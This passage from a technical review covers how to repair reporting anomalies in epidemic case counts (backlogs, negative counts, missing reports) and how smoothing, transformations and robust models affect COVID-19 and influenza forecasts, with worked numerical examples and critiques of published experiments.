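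Some researchers spread a spike over only two or three days. Majeed and colleagues average a sudden large increase with the one or two days before it. If the threshold flags a doubling, the example's counts for Friday, Saturday and Sunday would each become 190. Fellows and colleagues average two successive days if one count is more than twice the other, which would give 245 for both Saturday and Sunday. Both methods preserve the total but leave the latest count well above the true 160.

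Fellows and colleagues have a different rule for large places. If the previous day had more than 2,000 cases or deaths and the count then more than doubles, they treat the increase as a backlog and replace the new count with the previous day's. In a region 30 times the size of the one in the table, Saturday would have 2,700 cases and Sunday 12,000. The rule would change Sunday's count to 2,700 and drop the other 9,300 cases, although Sunday's true count was 4,800. The small region loses no cases after the same reporting failure.

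Krymova and colleagues leave large spikes to their trend-estimation method, which scales up earlier counts to move the excess into the more distant past. For a batch like Sweden's last one, which included cases more than seven months old, this is better than adding the cases to the past week, though most would still be assigned to the wrong days.

How much the choice of redistribution method matters depends on the forecasting method. The last-value baseline uses only Sunday's count, so it gives the same forecast whether the forecaster spreads the 240 old cases equally, in proportion or by true date. A model fitted to the whole week would be fitted to a different growth pattern in each case. The weekly total is the same under all three methods, but only because the backlog began and ended within the week. If half of the 240 cases had come from the week before, the correct total would be 790.

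### Repairs on the day of the forecast

Several of these repairs use only past data, so a forecaster can apply them to the latest count. They include setting a negative count to zero, deleting it, capping, carrying back, and Krymova and colleagues' estimate. Interpolation and averaging zeros both require a later count. Madlock-Brown and colleagues' rule can take several days to apply, because they copy a total only if the problem lasts no longer than three days.

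Moving cases to their true dates usually depends on the agency. A week after the spike, Ohio's data showed the backlogged deaths on the correct dates, but that was too late for forecasts made on 15 February 2021. Redistributing a backlog by hand, as Majeed and colleagues did, is possible in real time only if the health department publishes its report with the data.

The latest count may also be a zero that means "no report yet". Krymova and colleagues test this by averaging the previous week's daily counts, λ, and calculating the Poisson probability of a zero, e^(−λ). With an average of two cases a day, the probability is about 14%, so a real zero is quite possible, but with an average of 20 it is about two in a billion. When the probability is too low, they drop the zero from the data before forecasting.

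Even ordinary recent counts may be incomplete. In *Watch Out for the Case Backfill!*, Kelly (2022) looked at Philadelphia, where daily counts could change for up to a week after they were first published. The city had 4,119 cases on 28 December 2021, while a model had predicted a peak of about 680 a day, and Kelly asked how late additions to the counts might affect such predictions. Late additions would affect repairs, because if only 80% of last week's cases have arrived, the growth factor in Krymova and colleagues' formula is 20% too low, and so is the replacement for a negative count.

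Even a repair that is possible in real time can leak future information into a test of past forecasts. If a researcher applies the carrying-back rule once to the complete example series and then tests a forecast made on day 6, the repaired data already contain zeros on days 5 and 6 because of the correction on day 7. A forecaster on day 6 would have seen six counts of 100. To avoid this, the researcher has to repeat the repair for every forecast date, using the data vintage available on that date.

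### The uncertainty that one repaired series hides

Once −200 has been replaced with 57 or 100, the new value looks like any other observation. A model fitted to the repaired series treats that value as known, so its prediction intervals leave out the uncertainty about the repair.

Suppose now that the region in the first example has years of earlier data. If the deleted cases came from the latest week, the current level is about 57 cases a day. If they came from a year ago, it is about 100. A forecaster who considers the two equally likely can repair the series both ways, run the model on each version and combine the forecasts. The variance of the combined forecast is

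average variance within the versions + variance between their means.

If each model run has a standard deviation of 10 cases, the first term is 100. The two means are each 21.4 away from their average of 78.6, so the second term is about 459. The combined standard deviation is √559, or 23.6 cases, more than twice that of either run. Running the model on only one repaired series omits the second term, which is the larger one here.

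Case Western Reserve University's *Effective Reproduction Number (Rt)* describes filling a period of missing reports with modelled counts, then projecting cases for two weeks from a mixture of modelled and actual numbers. The university warned that its estimates remained volatile. Fellows and colleagues found that even after their repairs, the counts varied much more than a Poisson model would allow, so they let the amount of measurement error change over time.

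### Keeping a record that allows the repair to be undone

The repaired series is rarely enough to recover the original. Four counts of 100 followed by three zeros could be the published data or the result of carrying back a deficit. Scaling is only partly reversible. Dividing 57.1 by 4/7 restores the 100 cases on each of the first six days, but it also gives 100 on the seventh, where the agency published −200.

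The safest practice is to leave the published counts unchanged and put the repaired ones in a separate column, as CMU Delphi does. *Dataset of COVID-19 outbreak and potential predictive features in the USA* provides separate raw and processed versions for the same reason. For each repair, the forecaster also needs to record enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For the scaled version of the first example, an entry might look like this:

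| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the anomaly | Day 7 |
| Data vintage | As published on day 8 |
| Published count | −200 |
| Estimate before scaling | 100 |
| Days changed | 1 to 7 |
| Factor | 400/700 |
| Evidence | Cumulative count fell from 600 to 400; no agency note |
| Check again | When the agency revises days 1 to 7 |

The last entry matters because agencies often make the same correction later. Suppose the forecaster stored the repair only as "subtract 43 cases from each of days 1 to 6". A week later, the agency finds the duplicates and publishes 57 cases for each day. If the forecaster's software downloads the new data and applies the stored repair again, it reduces each of those days to 14 cases, about a quarter of the true number.

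## Smoothing, rescaling and models that tolerate outliers

Before repairing counts, a forecaster has to decide which ones are wrong. Smoothing changes every value, so it doesn't require that decision, but it only dilutes each anomaly and spreads it to days whose counts were right.

### Rolling means

A seven-day rolling mean replaces each count with the average of that day and the six days before it:

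s(t) = [x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−6)] / 7.

If a region with 100 cases a day reports 700 extra cases from a backlog on one day, the trailing seven-day mean is 200 on that day and the next six, then returns to 100. The mean spreads the backlog over later days, although those cases belong to days before the release.

Whether this helps the last-value baseline depends on the error measure. After the spike, the region returns to 100 cases a day. In the seven next-day forecasts made from the day of the spike onward, the baseline using raw counts is off by 700 once and exact six times. Using the rolling mean, it is off by 100 all seven times. The MAE is 100 either way, but the rolling mean lowers the RMSE from 265 to 100.

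The rolling mean also lags behind real changes. When cases grow by 10% a day, it is 23% below the latest count. A centred window avoids most of this lag. The textbook chapter *6.2 Moving averages* defines it as

s(t) = (1/m) Σ x(t+j), for j from −k to k, with m = 2k + 1.

For a seven-day centred mean, k is 3. In the same growing epidemic, this mean is only 2% too high, because the higher counts after day t slightly more than offset the lower ones before it. But it needs counts from the next three days, which aren't available on the day of the forecast. Some software shortens the window at the end of the series, so today's value is the average of only four counts. That average is 13% too low in the growing epidemic, and a spike of 700 today adds 175 to it instead of 100. If a researcher applies a centred mean to the complete series before testing old forecasts, each smoothed value includes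 future counts from the next three days.

Incomplete recent counts make the end of the series less accurate. Ackland, Ackland and colleagues (2022), in *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data*, found that Scotland's final count for the latest day was typically 2.9 times the first published figure. The factors for the previous two days were 1.05 and 1.005. In a region with a steady 100 cases a day, these delays alone would make the latest seven-day mean 10% too low. The delays were regular enough for Ackland and colleagues to correct for them.

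They also tried a seven-day mean, but found that it systematically flattened peaks and filled troughs. To remove the weekly cycle, they multiplied each weekday's counts by its own constant, so that every weekday had the same total over the whole period. The weekly pattern broke down over Christmas, so they replaced 12 days of counts with a straight line that preserved the total.

### Exponentially weighted averages and the Kalman filter

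An exponentially weighted average gives recent counts more weight and never drops an old one completely:

s(t) = a x(t) + (1 − a) s(t−1).

The constant a lies between 0 and 1. The table shows how many of the 700 extra cases appear in each smoothed value.

| Smoother | 3 days before | Day of spike | 3 days after | 6 days after | 7 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day mean | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
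| Centred seven-day mean | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponentially weighted, a = 0.25 | 0 | 175 | 74 | 31 | 23 |

Exponential smoothing can also produce forecasts directly. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* applied methods from this family to global cumulative totals in March 2020. Software often chooses the smoothing weight a by minimising past squared forecast errors, so one spike can distort both a and the smoothed average. If a new value is too far from its forecast, a robust version moves it closer to that forecast before averaging it.

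The Kalman filter calculates the weight from two variances. In its simplest form, each count is an underlying level plus reporting noise with variance V, and the level changes from day to day by a random amount with variance W. If P is the variance of the error in the predicted level, the filter updates the level by

new level = predicted level + K × (count − predicted level), where K = P / (P + V).

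The next day's P is (1 − K)P + W. With V = 3,600 and W = 300, K settles at 0.25, and the filter becomes the exponentially weighted average in the table. The filter doesn't automatically discount a spike, because K doesn't depend on the count. But a forecaster who knows that today's count contains a backlog can raise V for that day. Multiplying V by 100 reduces the spike's effect on the level from 175 cases to about 2. On a day without a report, the filter skips the update and P grows by W, so the extra uncertainty carries over into the forecast. According to *Learning from the past*, one team in the European Forecast Hub, ILM-EKF, included a Kalman filter in its method.

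### How STL resists a spike

STL, which some outlier detectors use, can also supply a smoothed trend. According to R Documentation's *stl {stats}*, it smooths the values for each position in the cycle separately. For daily cases with a weekly cycle, it smooths all the Mondays, then all the Tuesdays, and so on. It then subtracts this weekly pattern, smooths what is left to get the trend, and repeats the process a few times.

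The robust version adds an outer loop that gives each day a weight based on its remainder r. The usual weight is

(1 − (r/h)²)² if |r| < h, and 0 otherwise,

where h is six times the median absolute remainder. If that median is 10 cases, a day with a remainder of 30 has a weight of 0.56 and a day with a remainder of 700 has a weight of zero. STL then fits the trend again with these weights, and the spike ends up in the remainder. Users have to switch this option on in statsmodels' *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (STL)*, a widely used Python implementation.

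The latest day is again the hardest, because STL has neighbouring days on only one side of it. If STL gives a low weight to the first steep day of a real wave, the trend does not show the wave until several more high counts arrive.

OTexts' *6.8 Forecasting with decomposition* recommends forecasting a decomposed series by repeating its latest seasonal pattern and predicting the rest with any non-seasonal method.

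### Rescaling a series that contains a spike

The rescaling method determines how much a spike distorts the other rescaled values. For example, a series might have 100 daily counts, with 99 spread evenly between 50 and 150 and one spike of 1,500.

| Method | Formula | Ordinary counts become | Spike becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − min) / (max − min) | 0 to 0.069 | 1 |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | −0.45 to 0.25 | 9.7 |
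| Logarithm | log x | 3.91 to 5.01 | 7.31 |
| Median and IQR | (x − median) / IQR | −1.00 to 0.98 | 27.7 |
| Quantile rank | share of counts no larger than x | 0.01 to 0.99 | 1 |

Because of the spike, min-max rescaling compresses the ordinary counts into 6.9% of the range (100/1,450) instead of all of it. The spike also distorts z-scores by raising the standard deviation from 29 to 142. It hardly changes the median and IQR, so rescaling with those keeps the ordinary counts on a sensible scale and leaves the spike extreme.

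Replacing counts with ranks limits the spike's influence the most, but it also discards the distances between counts. The spike would have a rank of 1 whether it was 151 or 15,000, and so would the peak of a real wave.

The compression from the first two methods does not change the forecasts, in cases, of a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares with an intercept, because the coefficients adjust. It can matter a great deal for neural networks and for models that penalise large coefficients. It also changes how large errors appear. In the example, an error of 14.5 cases is 0.01 on the min-max scale, but it would be 0.145 without the spike. Errors therefore have to be converted back into cases before they can be compared.

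The scaling constants must come only from the training data. Suppose cases peak at 500 before the forecast date, and a later wave reaches 5,000. If the researcher takes the maximum from the whole series, no training value exceeds 0.1, which reveals that a wave ten times as large is coming. With the correct maximum of 500, the later peak has a scaled value of 10, so a network whose output can't exceed 1 will never predict more than 500 cases. Ranks have the same ceiling, because they are converted back to cases using the training counts, none of which is above 500.

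### Converting predictions back

Min-max values and z-scores convert back by simple multiplication and addition. Logarithms need more care. If the forecast for log x has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

median of x = exp(μ), and mean of x = exp(μ + σ²/2).

SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* notes that simply reversing a log transformation gives the median, which minimises expected absolute error. The median is therefore the right point forecast for the MAE and the WIS, while the mean is right for the RMSE. With a median of 1,000 cases and σ = 0.5 on the log scale, the mean is 1,133. *Identifying and overcoming transformation bias in forecasting models* describes models whose forecasts had almost no bias in log units but were too low after conversion to the original units. Some software, such as fable, adjusts the forecast to the mean automatically.

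Prediction intervals keep their coverage when both ends are converted back to case counts. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 375 to 2,664 cases and extends much further above the median than below it. *3.2 Transformations and adjustments*, another textbook chapter, notes that transformations sometimes barely change the forecasts but greatly affect the intervals.

The difference between median and mean also matters when daily forecasts are added into weekly totals. *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (R-bloggers, 2014) explains that medians, unlike means, can't be added up. Seven daily medians of 1,000 add up to 7,000, but the expected weekly total is 7,932.

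Averaging growth factors causes a similar error. Ackland and colleagues give the example of cases that double in one generation of infections and halve in the next, ending where they started. The arithmetic average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, and applying it twice implies a rise of 56%. Averaging the logarithms gives the correct factor of 1.

### Extrapolating a robust trend

Krymova and colleagues built a worldwide forecasting system around robust STL. They repair negative counts and missing reports first, so its input is already partly cleaned.

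The system fits STL to overlapping six-week windows and blends their trends, so the weekly pattern can change over time. It removes the outliers STL identifies, adds their cases to earlier days and estimates the trend again. Then it extends the latest slope for a week, in a straight line if the trend is rising and on a log scale if it is falling. If the trend rose from 100 to 110 on the last day, the straight line reaches 180 after seven more days, whereas constant exponential growth would reach 214. If the trend fell from 110 to 100, the log scale gives 51 after seven days, whereas a straight line would give 30 and reach zero three days later.

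Ackland and colleagues offer some support for this caution about growth. In their UK data, assuming exponential growth predicted the next day's count no better than assuming linear growth, and repeating the latest count gave a smaller error than either.

Krymova and colleagues tested one-week forecasts from April 2020, using only the data available on each forecast date. They scored the forecasts against the data as of 10 January 2022 and used the previous week's average as the baseline. Their main test covered 80 countries with regular reporting and few outliers, and they reported the other 101 countries separately.

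| Countries in which the method beat the baseline | Regular reporting (80) | Others (101) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 72 (90%) | 42 (42%) |
| Median absolute error | 66 (83%) | 29 (29%) |
| WIS | 71 (89%) | 63 (62%) |

In the United States, the method's MAE and WIS were 25% lower than the baseline's. The weaker results in the second group are partly due to very low case numbers. Irregular reporting also makes the weekly totals used as targets a poor measure of the underlying trend, so a forecast can follow the epidemic correctly and still score badly.

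The method also did well against other teams in the European Hub between April and December 2021. Its WIS ranked among the best three of seven methods in 25 of 31 countries, but it was worse than the Hub's baseline in five. The Hub's ensemble ranked among the best three in all 31.

These results show that the whole system worked well in countries with good data, but they don't isolate the effect of resisting outliers. The baseline has no trend, and the method beat it mainly when cases were rising or falling by more than 3%. A fair test of robustness would compare the same extrapolation with and without STL's robust weights.

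A robust trend can't predict a turning point either. When Ireland decided on a lockdown on 21 October 2020, the system predicted another week of growth, but cases started falling almost immediately.

### Negative binomial models with changing dispersion

Instead of altering the counts, a model can assume that they are noisier than a Poisson distribution allows. A negative binomial distribution with mean λ and dispersion parameter φ has variance

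λ + λ²/φ,

so a smaller φ means more noise. With a mean of 100 cases, the standard deviation is 33 if φ is 10 and 100 if φ is 1.

A constant φ makes the intervals wider but doesn't necessarily protect the estimated mean. If six days have 100 cases, one has 800 and the model assumes the same mean for all seven, both the Poisson and the negative binomial estimate a mean of 200. The extra noise reduces the influence of every day equally. To reduce the influence of the spike, φ has to be lower on that day than on the others, because each day's weight is

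φ(t) / [λ + φ(t)].

If φ is 1 on the day of the spike and 10 on the other days, the estimated mean falls from 200 to about 112.

Fellows and colleagues found that a constant dispersion fitted US case and death counts poorly, so they estimated φ separately for each day. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, then another to the squared differences from the first curve to estimate the variance over time. The formula above then gives φ = λ²/(variance − λ). For example, a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,600 give φ = 4. Because the variance curve is smooth, a single spike also lowers the weight of the good days around it, so the method suits a few weeks of erratic reporting better than one bad day.

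A model can also let φ depend on past counts. Barreto-Souza, Piancastelli and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Varying Dispersion Integer-Valued GARCH Models*, use

λ(t) = β₀ + β₁ x(t−1) + β₂ λ(t−1)

φ(t) = α₀ + α₁ x(t−1) + α₂ φ(t−1).

In a test on 646 weeks of measles cases from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, the model with varying φ had a lower RMSE over 446 one-week forecasts than the same model with constant φ.

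That result doesn't show that the model tolerates reporting errors. This week's φ depends on earlier weeks, so a backlog that arrives this week can't lower it. The estimated α₁ is positive, which means that φ rises after a high count and the model assumes less relative noise the week after a spike. The estimated β₁ is 0.58, so 700 extra cases this week would raise next week's predicted mean by about 405.

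Constant dispersion is still common. *Daily Forecasting of New Cases for Regional Epidemics of Coronavirus Disease 2019* (2020) estimates one value for the whole series, and *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) uses one for each of its two models. *Reservoir* (2026), a large set of simulated epidemics for training forecasting models, draws one value per simulation, with a median of 50. With a dispersion of 50, a day with a mean of 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of 145, so a backlog of several thousand cases would be almost impossible. *Reservoir* therefore simulates weekday effects, laboratory batches and reporting delays separately.

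### A separate term for outliers

In *Nonsmooth convex optimization to estimate the Covid-19 reproduction number space-time evolution*, Pascal, Abry and colleagues (2021) estimate the outliers and the reproduction number R in a single step. R is the average number of people each infected person infects. The method estimates current and past transmission but does not forecast cases.

Let A(t) be a weighted sum of earlier counts, with weights that reflect the usual time between one person's symptoms and those of the people they infect. The average is 6.6 days. The expected count on day t is

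R(t) × A(t) + O(t),

where O(t) is the outlier, which can be positive or negative. Without O, the natural estimate of R is today's count divided by A. If A is 100 and the region reports 800 cases, R jumps to 8.

With O included, many combinations of R and O would fit the data perfectly, so the method adds penalties. For a single country, it minimises

misfit + 3.5 Σ |R(t) − ½R(t−1) − ½R(t+1)| + 0.025 Σ |O(t)|.

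The first penalty discourages sudden bends in R. The second adds up absolute values, which tends to make most outliers exactly zero and leave a few large ones. Before fitting, Pascal and colleagues divide the counts by their standard deviation over the whole pandemic, so that the same penalties work for large and small countries. (A test of past forecasts would need a standard deviation calculated only from data available at the time.)

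For a series with a standard deviation of 100 cases, a spike of 700 has a scaled size of 7. Treating it as an outlier adds a penalty of 0.025 × 7 = 0.175, while raising R from 1 to 8 for one day adds 49, so the method treats the spike as an outlier. But if cases really double from 100 to 200 today, the penalty is 0.025 for an outlier and 1.75 for a change in R. The method will therefore attribute the first day of a sudden wave to reporting too, until later counts increase the penalty for that explanation.

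Pascal and colleagues compared this with a two-step method that first replaces counts more than 2.5 standard deviations from a seven-day median, then estimates R without an outlier term. In French data from early 2021, both methods corrected the low weekend counts, but the two-step method missed the smaller excess on the following working days. For example, if five days have 100 cases, Sunday has none and Monday has 120, the standard deviation is about 40. The two-step method replaces Sunday's count, which is just over 2.5 standard deviations from the median, but keeps Monday's, which is only half a standard deviation away.

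The one-step estimates of R were much smoother, especially around the long Easter weekend. This doesn't prove that they were more accurate, because the true R is unknown and the penalty forces the estimates to be smooth. *Temporal evolution of the Covid19 pandemic reproduction number* (2022) adds that the method assumes outliers are isolated, an assumption that a backlog spread over two weeks would violate. It also warns that an approximation in the original method probably biases the estimates of R. *Risk Estimate under a Time-Varying Autoregressive Model for Data-Driven Reproduction Number Estimation* (2024) extends this work to weekly counts and chooses the penalty from the data.

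*Learning from the past* describes how other researchers turn estimates of R into forecasts by holding R constant and multiplying it by the weighted sum of past infections, A(t). Doing this with the estimates from Pascal and colleagues would also require subtracting the estimated outliers from the past counts before calculating A(t), because it still contains the original counts. Without that correction, a spike of 700 would have a weight of about 11% in A(t) three days later, adding about 76 cases to a forecast that should be 100, even if R were exactly right.

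## What experiments found when the input data were cleaned

Few studies have run the same forecasting model on raw and cleaned data and compared the errors. In those that have, cleaning sometimes cut the error by 40–50% and sometimes increased it. The largest reductions came from correcting for reporting delays and from transforming skewed data, but neither method repairs individual anomalies.

### Leaving zeros and outliers out of training

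In the widest test, Lyu and colleagues ran 14 forecasting methods on 11 datasets (nine daily and two weekly) from the SPATIALEPIBENCH collection. Eleven of the methods combine a region's history with that of its neighbours. The other three use only the region's history: the last-value baseline, an autoregressive model and DLinear, a simple linear model.

Each model used the latest 12 values to forecast up to four weeks ahead, for both daily and weekly data. Lyu and colleagues retrained the models from scratch every eight steps on the latest 100 observations.

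They then tested several modifications, including a filter for suspicious values. During training, a model adjusts its coefficients to reduce its error on past data. The filter ignores that error whenever the value to be predicted was zero or outside the 1.5 × IQR limits. It leaves the model's input data unchanged. If a region never reports on Sundays, the filter stops the model from learning to predict Sunday's false zero, but that zero is still the latest input when the model forecasts Monday.

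The filter cut RMSE by more than 20% for some pairings of method and dataset. Adding the day of the week or the week of the year as a model input could help as much. But modifications raised the error more often than they lowered it, and none helped in every case.

RMSE fell by 9% on average when Lyu and colleagues used the best combination of modifications for each method and dataset. They call this result optimistic because it assumes that the forecaster picks the right combination. Choices unrelated to cleaning can matter as much. For example, doubling the training history to 200 days reduced the error of the best method on US state cases by about 10%.

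The filter can hurt partly because the main RMSE still includes the zeros and outliers. Suppose a region has 100 cases a day, reports nothing at weekends and reports 300 cases on Mondays. A model trained on all the data can learn this schedule and predict it exactly. With the filter, the model learns only from Tuesdays to Fridays, since Monday's 300 is an outlier among counts of 100, and it predicts 100 every day. That is right about the epidemic, but the RMSE against the reported counts is

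√[(100² + 100² + 200²) / 7] ≈ 93.

The filter may also remove real waves, because the 1.5 × IQR rule flags many genuine peaks. Even with their best modifications, all the methods predicted far too few cases during outbreaks. Ignoring the highest values in training could worsen this underprediction, though Lyu and colleagues don't report the filter's effect on it separately.

When zeros and outliers were also excluded from scoring, many methods' RMSE relative to the last-value baseline improved by 10–25%. The forecasts were unchanged, so this result does not show whether cleaner input helps. It does suggest that much of the models' underperformance against the baseline came from days with zeros or extreme values. On US state case counts, the best-modified methods beat the baseline at nearly every horizon once those days were excluded, but this was not true of every dataset.

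Datasets with many outliers were not clearly harder to forecast. Lyu and colleagues divided 14 datasets into two groups of seven by their share of outliers. The methods that use only a region's own history had an average error 1.14 times the baseline's in the group with more outliers and 1.12 times in the other. But outliers also raise the baseline's error, so the ratio could stay the same even if the methods' own error rose.

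All of these tests used finalised data, which probably contained fewer negative counts and backlogs than a forecaster would have seen at the time, because agencies and data collectors had since made corrections.

### Four smoothers and no unsmoothed control

*Smoothing Techniques for Improving COVID-19 Time Series Forecasting Across Countries* (Zbezhkhovska and Chumachenko, 2025) compared a rolling mean, an exponentially weighted average, a Kalman filter and the trend from STL, each combined with four models. Two of the models, the LSTM and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), are neural networks. The other two, XGBoost and LightGBM, add up the predictions of many small decision trees.

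The data were weekly COVID-19 case counts in Ukraine, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Greece from 2020 to 2024. The researchers trained each model once per country and horizon, then tested it on 12 or 24 weeks beginning in June or September 2024. The table shows which combination had the lowest RMSE.

| Country | Best for 12 weeks | RMSE | Best for 24 weeks | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | LSTM, rolling mean | 33.9 | TFT, STL | 144.5 |
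| Bulgaria | TFT, rolling mean | 41.7 | TFT, Kalman filter | 56.1 |
| Slovenia | TFT, rolling mean | 22.3 | TFT, Kalman filter | 19.8 |
| Greece | TFT, rolling mean | 604.2 | XGBoost, STL | 434.0 |

Zbezhkhovska and Chumachenko then used an analysis of variance, which tests whether average errors differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The choice of model had a significant effect on MAPE (p = 0.008), but the choice of smoother did not (p = 0.22).

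It would be easy to conclude that smoothing makes no difference, but the experiment could not have shown this. Four smoothers, four models, four countries and two horizons give

4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 combinations,

which is exactly the number in the paper. An unsmoothed version of each series would have raised it to 160. The analysis therefore compares the smoothers only with each other. If all four had halved the error, it would still have found no effect.

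The paper is inconsistent about which smoothing method works best. For 12-week forecasts in Slovenia, one table lists "None" as the best, while another lists the rolling mean (by RMSE) and the Kalman filter (by MAE). The discussion reports that the rolling mean and STL cut the neural networks' RMSE by more than 60% in three countries, but does not give the baseline.

The smoothers' settings are also a problem because they suit daily data, not weekly totals. A seven-point mean of weekly totals covers seven weeks instead of seven days. STL with a period of seven estimates a pattern that repeats every seven weeks, which has no obvious reason to exist. Zbezhkhovska and Chumachenko say the neural networks improved because smoothing removed the weekly cycle, but summing the daily counts into weekly totals had already removed it.

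The rolling mean is also centred, so each smoothed value includes the next three weeks. If the researchers smoothed each series before setting aside the test period, as their description suggests, the end of the training data contained part of the answer. Suppose a country has 700 cases a week until the test begins and 1,400 a week afterwards. The smoothed value for the last training week is

(4 × 700 + 3 × 1,400) / 7 = 1,000,

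so the training data already show a rise that has not happened yet. The rolling mean had the lowest RMSE in all four countries at 12 weeks and in none at 24. Leakage could produce this pattern, since three weeks are a quarter of the shorter test and only an eighth of the longer one, but there may be other explanations.

Even the finding about models is weak. The lowest MAPE for 12-week forecasts was 0.4 in Ukraine and 13.7 million in Greece, where some weekly counts were close to zero. A few errors that large can dominate an analysis of variance. With MAE and RMSE, neither the model nor the smoother had a significant effect. But those measures depend on the size of the epidemic, and the analysis included no term for the country. Even a 20% cut in every error from smoothing would be hard to detect when the best RMSE is 22 in Slovenia and 604 in Greece.

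### Transforming counts before z-scores

Neural networks often receive case counts as z-scores, which a few extreme values can distort. In *Statistical Transformations and Normalization Strategies in Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Rana tested whether transforming the counts first helps, for example with logarithms or square roots. These transformations keep every anomaly in the series but reduce a spike's influence on the fit.

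Rana used three weekly US series: patients with influenza-like illness from 2002 to 2020, COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2022, and detections of the respiratory virus RSV. The models were three kinds of Transformer, a neural network that learns which parts of its input to weight most heavily. Rana converted all forecasts back to the original units and calculated the MAE and the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the observed value.

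The table gives the change in error compared with z-scores alone, averaged over all horizons. A minus sign means a lower error.

| Series | Model | Logarithm, sMAPE | Logarithm, MAE | Square root, sMAPE | Square root, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like illness | PatchTST | −39% | −20% | −30% | −10% |
| Influenza-like illness | iTransformer | −30% | −13% | −22% | −9% |
| Influenza-like illness | TimeXer | −12% | −2% | −10% | −3% |
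| COVID-19 deaths | PatchTST | +6% | +2% | −14% | −12% |
| COVID-19 deaths | iTransformer | +23% | +43% | −1% | +23% |
| COVID-19 deaths | TimeXer | −6% | −4% | −15% | −17% |
| RSV detections | PatchTST | −39% | +14% | −36% | −7% |
| RSV detections | iTransformer | −44% | −4% | −34% | −5% |
| RSV detections | TimeXer | −36% | +11% | −36% | 0% |

The three other transformations in the experiment had a higher error than plain z-scores in 22 of 90 comparisons, so the results don't support Rana's claim that every transformation outperformed plain z-scores in all the models.

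The log transform worked badly for COVID-19 deaths because of the low counts in the first weeks of the pandemic. The series starts with weekly totals of 1, 15 and 42 deaths and later exceeds 10,000. With log(1 + x), the rise from 1 to 15 deaths is three times as large as the rise from 10,000 to 20,000. The early counts therefore strongly influence training, although errors in them hardly affect the MAE.

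The RSV results also depend on the error measure. Taking logarithms cut the sMAPE by more than a third in every model but raised the MAE in two of the three models. Training on logarithms favours small relative errors, including in weeks with few detections, and can leave larger absolute errors at the winter peak. A hospital planning for that peak would probably prefer the square-root transform here.

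A third transformation, Box–Cox, uses the data to choose its own strength:

(x^λ − 1) / λ.

The Box–Cox transformation approaches the logarithm as λ approaches zero, and is equivalent to the square root at λ = 0.5. The software chose a λ of about 0.19 for influenza-like illness, −0.01 for RSV and 0.47 for COVID-19 deaths. The value for deaths is close to 0.5, which fits the square root's better results on that data. Even so, Box–Cox raised iTransformer's MAE for deaths by 13%. The related Yeo–Johnson transformation also accepts negative numbers, so software could apply it to a count of −40 without an error message even though the count is wrong.

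Rana also tested a change that could make anomalies more harmful. Many Transformers subtract the mean of the recent input before forecasting and add it back afterwards. Rana's version instead adds back the latest value for the nearest weeks, which cut PatchTST's sMAPE for influenza-like illness by 25%. But if nine weekly totals of 700 are followed by one of 1,400 that includes a backlog, the near forecasts start from 1,400 rather than the ten-week mean of 770, twice as high as they should. Rana notes that the method loses its advantage when the latest week is an outlier, but doesn't report results for such weeks separately.

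### Removing reporting delays

In Spain's first COVID-19 wave, reported deaths peaked on 1 April 2020, and the number of people recorded as infectious peaked 22 days later. If a roughly constant share of infectious people die each day, the two peaks should coincide. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting delays*, attribute the gap to different delays in reporting infections, recoveries and deaths. If a share p(m) of cases enters the published count after m days, then

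reported(t) = Σ p(m) × new(t − m).

Ma and colleagues tried ten million random settings for the delays and kept the one that best aligned the three series. They then reversed the formula to estimate when the events really happened.

In one forecasting test, researchers fitted the same simple epidemic model twice in each of eight regions, once to the reported data and once to the data with delays removed. Before scoring the second version, they put the delays back into its forecasts so that they could compare both versions with the same reported counts. Otherwise, part of any difference in error could have come from scoring the versions against different data.

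Removing the delays cut RMSE by up to 50%. It nearly halved the error in Denmark and helped substantially in Spain, but it helped only slightly in Germany and made little difference in Wuhan and Hubei. Ma and colleagues suggest that the method failed in the two Chinese regions because it assumes constant delays, while testing there was expanding quickly. Hubei's testing capacity grew from 200 to 2,000 people a day by 27 January 2020.

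They also suggest that a forecaster could tell in advance whether the correction will help by checking how well the three series line up after the correction. But in their estimates for the first wave, Denmark, which gained the most, and Hubei, which gained little, had almost the same alignment scores, 0.72 and 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A backlog also breaks the assumption of constant delays, because some cases suddenly take much longer than usual to appear. Reversing the formula can then magnify the anomaly, for example when half of all cases normally appear on the same day and half on the next.

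| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True new cases | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Reported | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Estimate from the reported counts | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Reported, with 100 old cases on day 2 | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Estimate from those counts | 100 | 400 | 200 |

The 100 old cases have become an overcount of 200 on day 2 and an undercount of 200 on day 3, which makes a growing epidemic seem to shrink. Forecasters therefore need to repair sudden anomalies before removing delays.

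### Dropping or correcting the latest weeks

Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022), in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, tested ways to forecast from recent counts that are still incomplete. The first count included only about 5% of a week's eventual cases for dengue in Puerto Rico from 1990 to 2009, compared with 70–90% for influenza-like illness in the United States from 2010 to 2019.

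For each week, they reconstructed the data a forecaster would have had and ran two forecasting models on several versions of it. They scored every forecast against the final counts. They also ran both models on the final counts, which nobody had at the time, to see how well the models could do with perfect reporting.

The simplest repair was to drop the latest one to three weeks of data, when counts were still incomplete. For dengue, forecast error was similar or lower than when those weeks were kept, and the prediction intervals contained more of the outcomes. For national influenza-like illness, the error was similar or higher. In simulations, dropping recent weeks helped when the first count included less than about half of the eventual cases.

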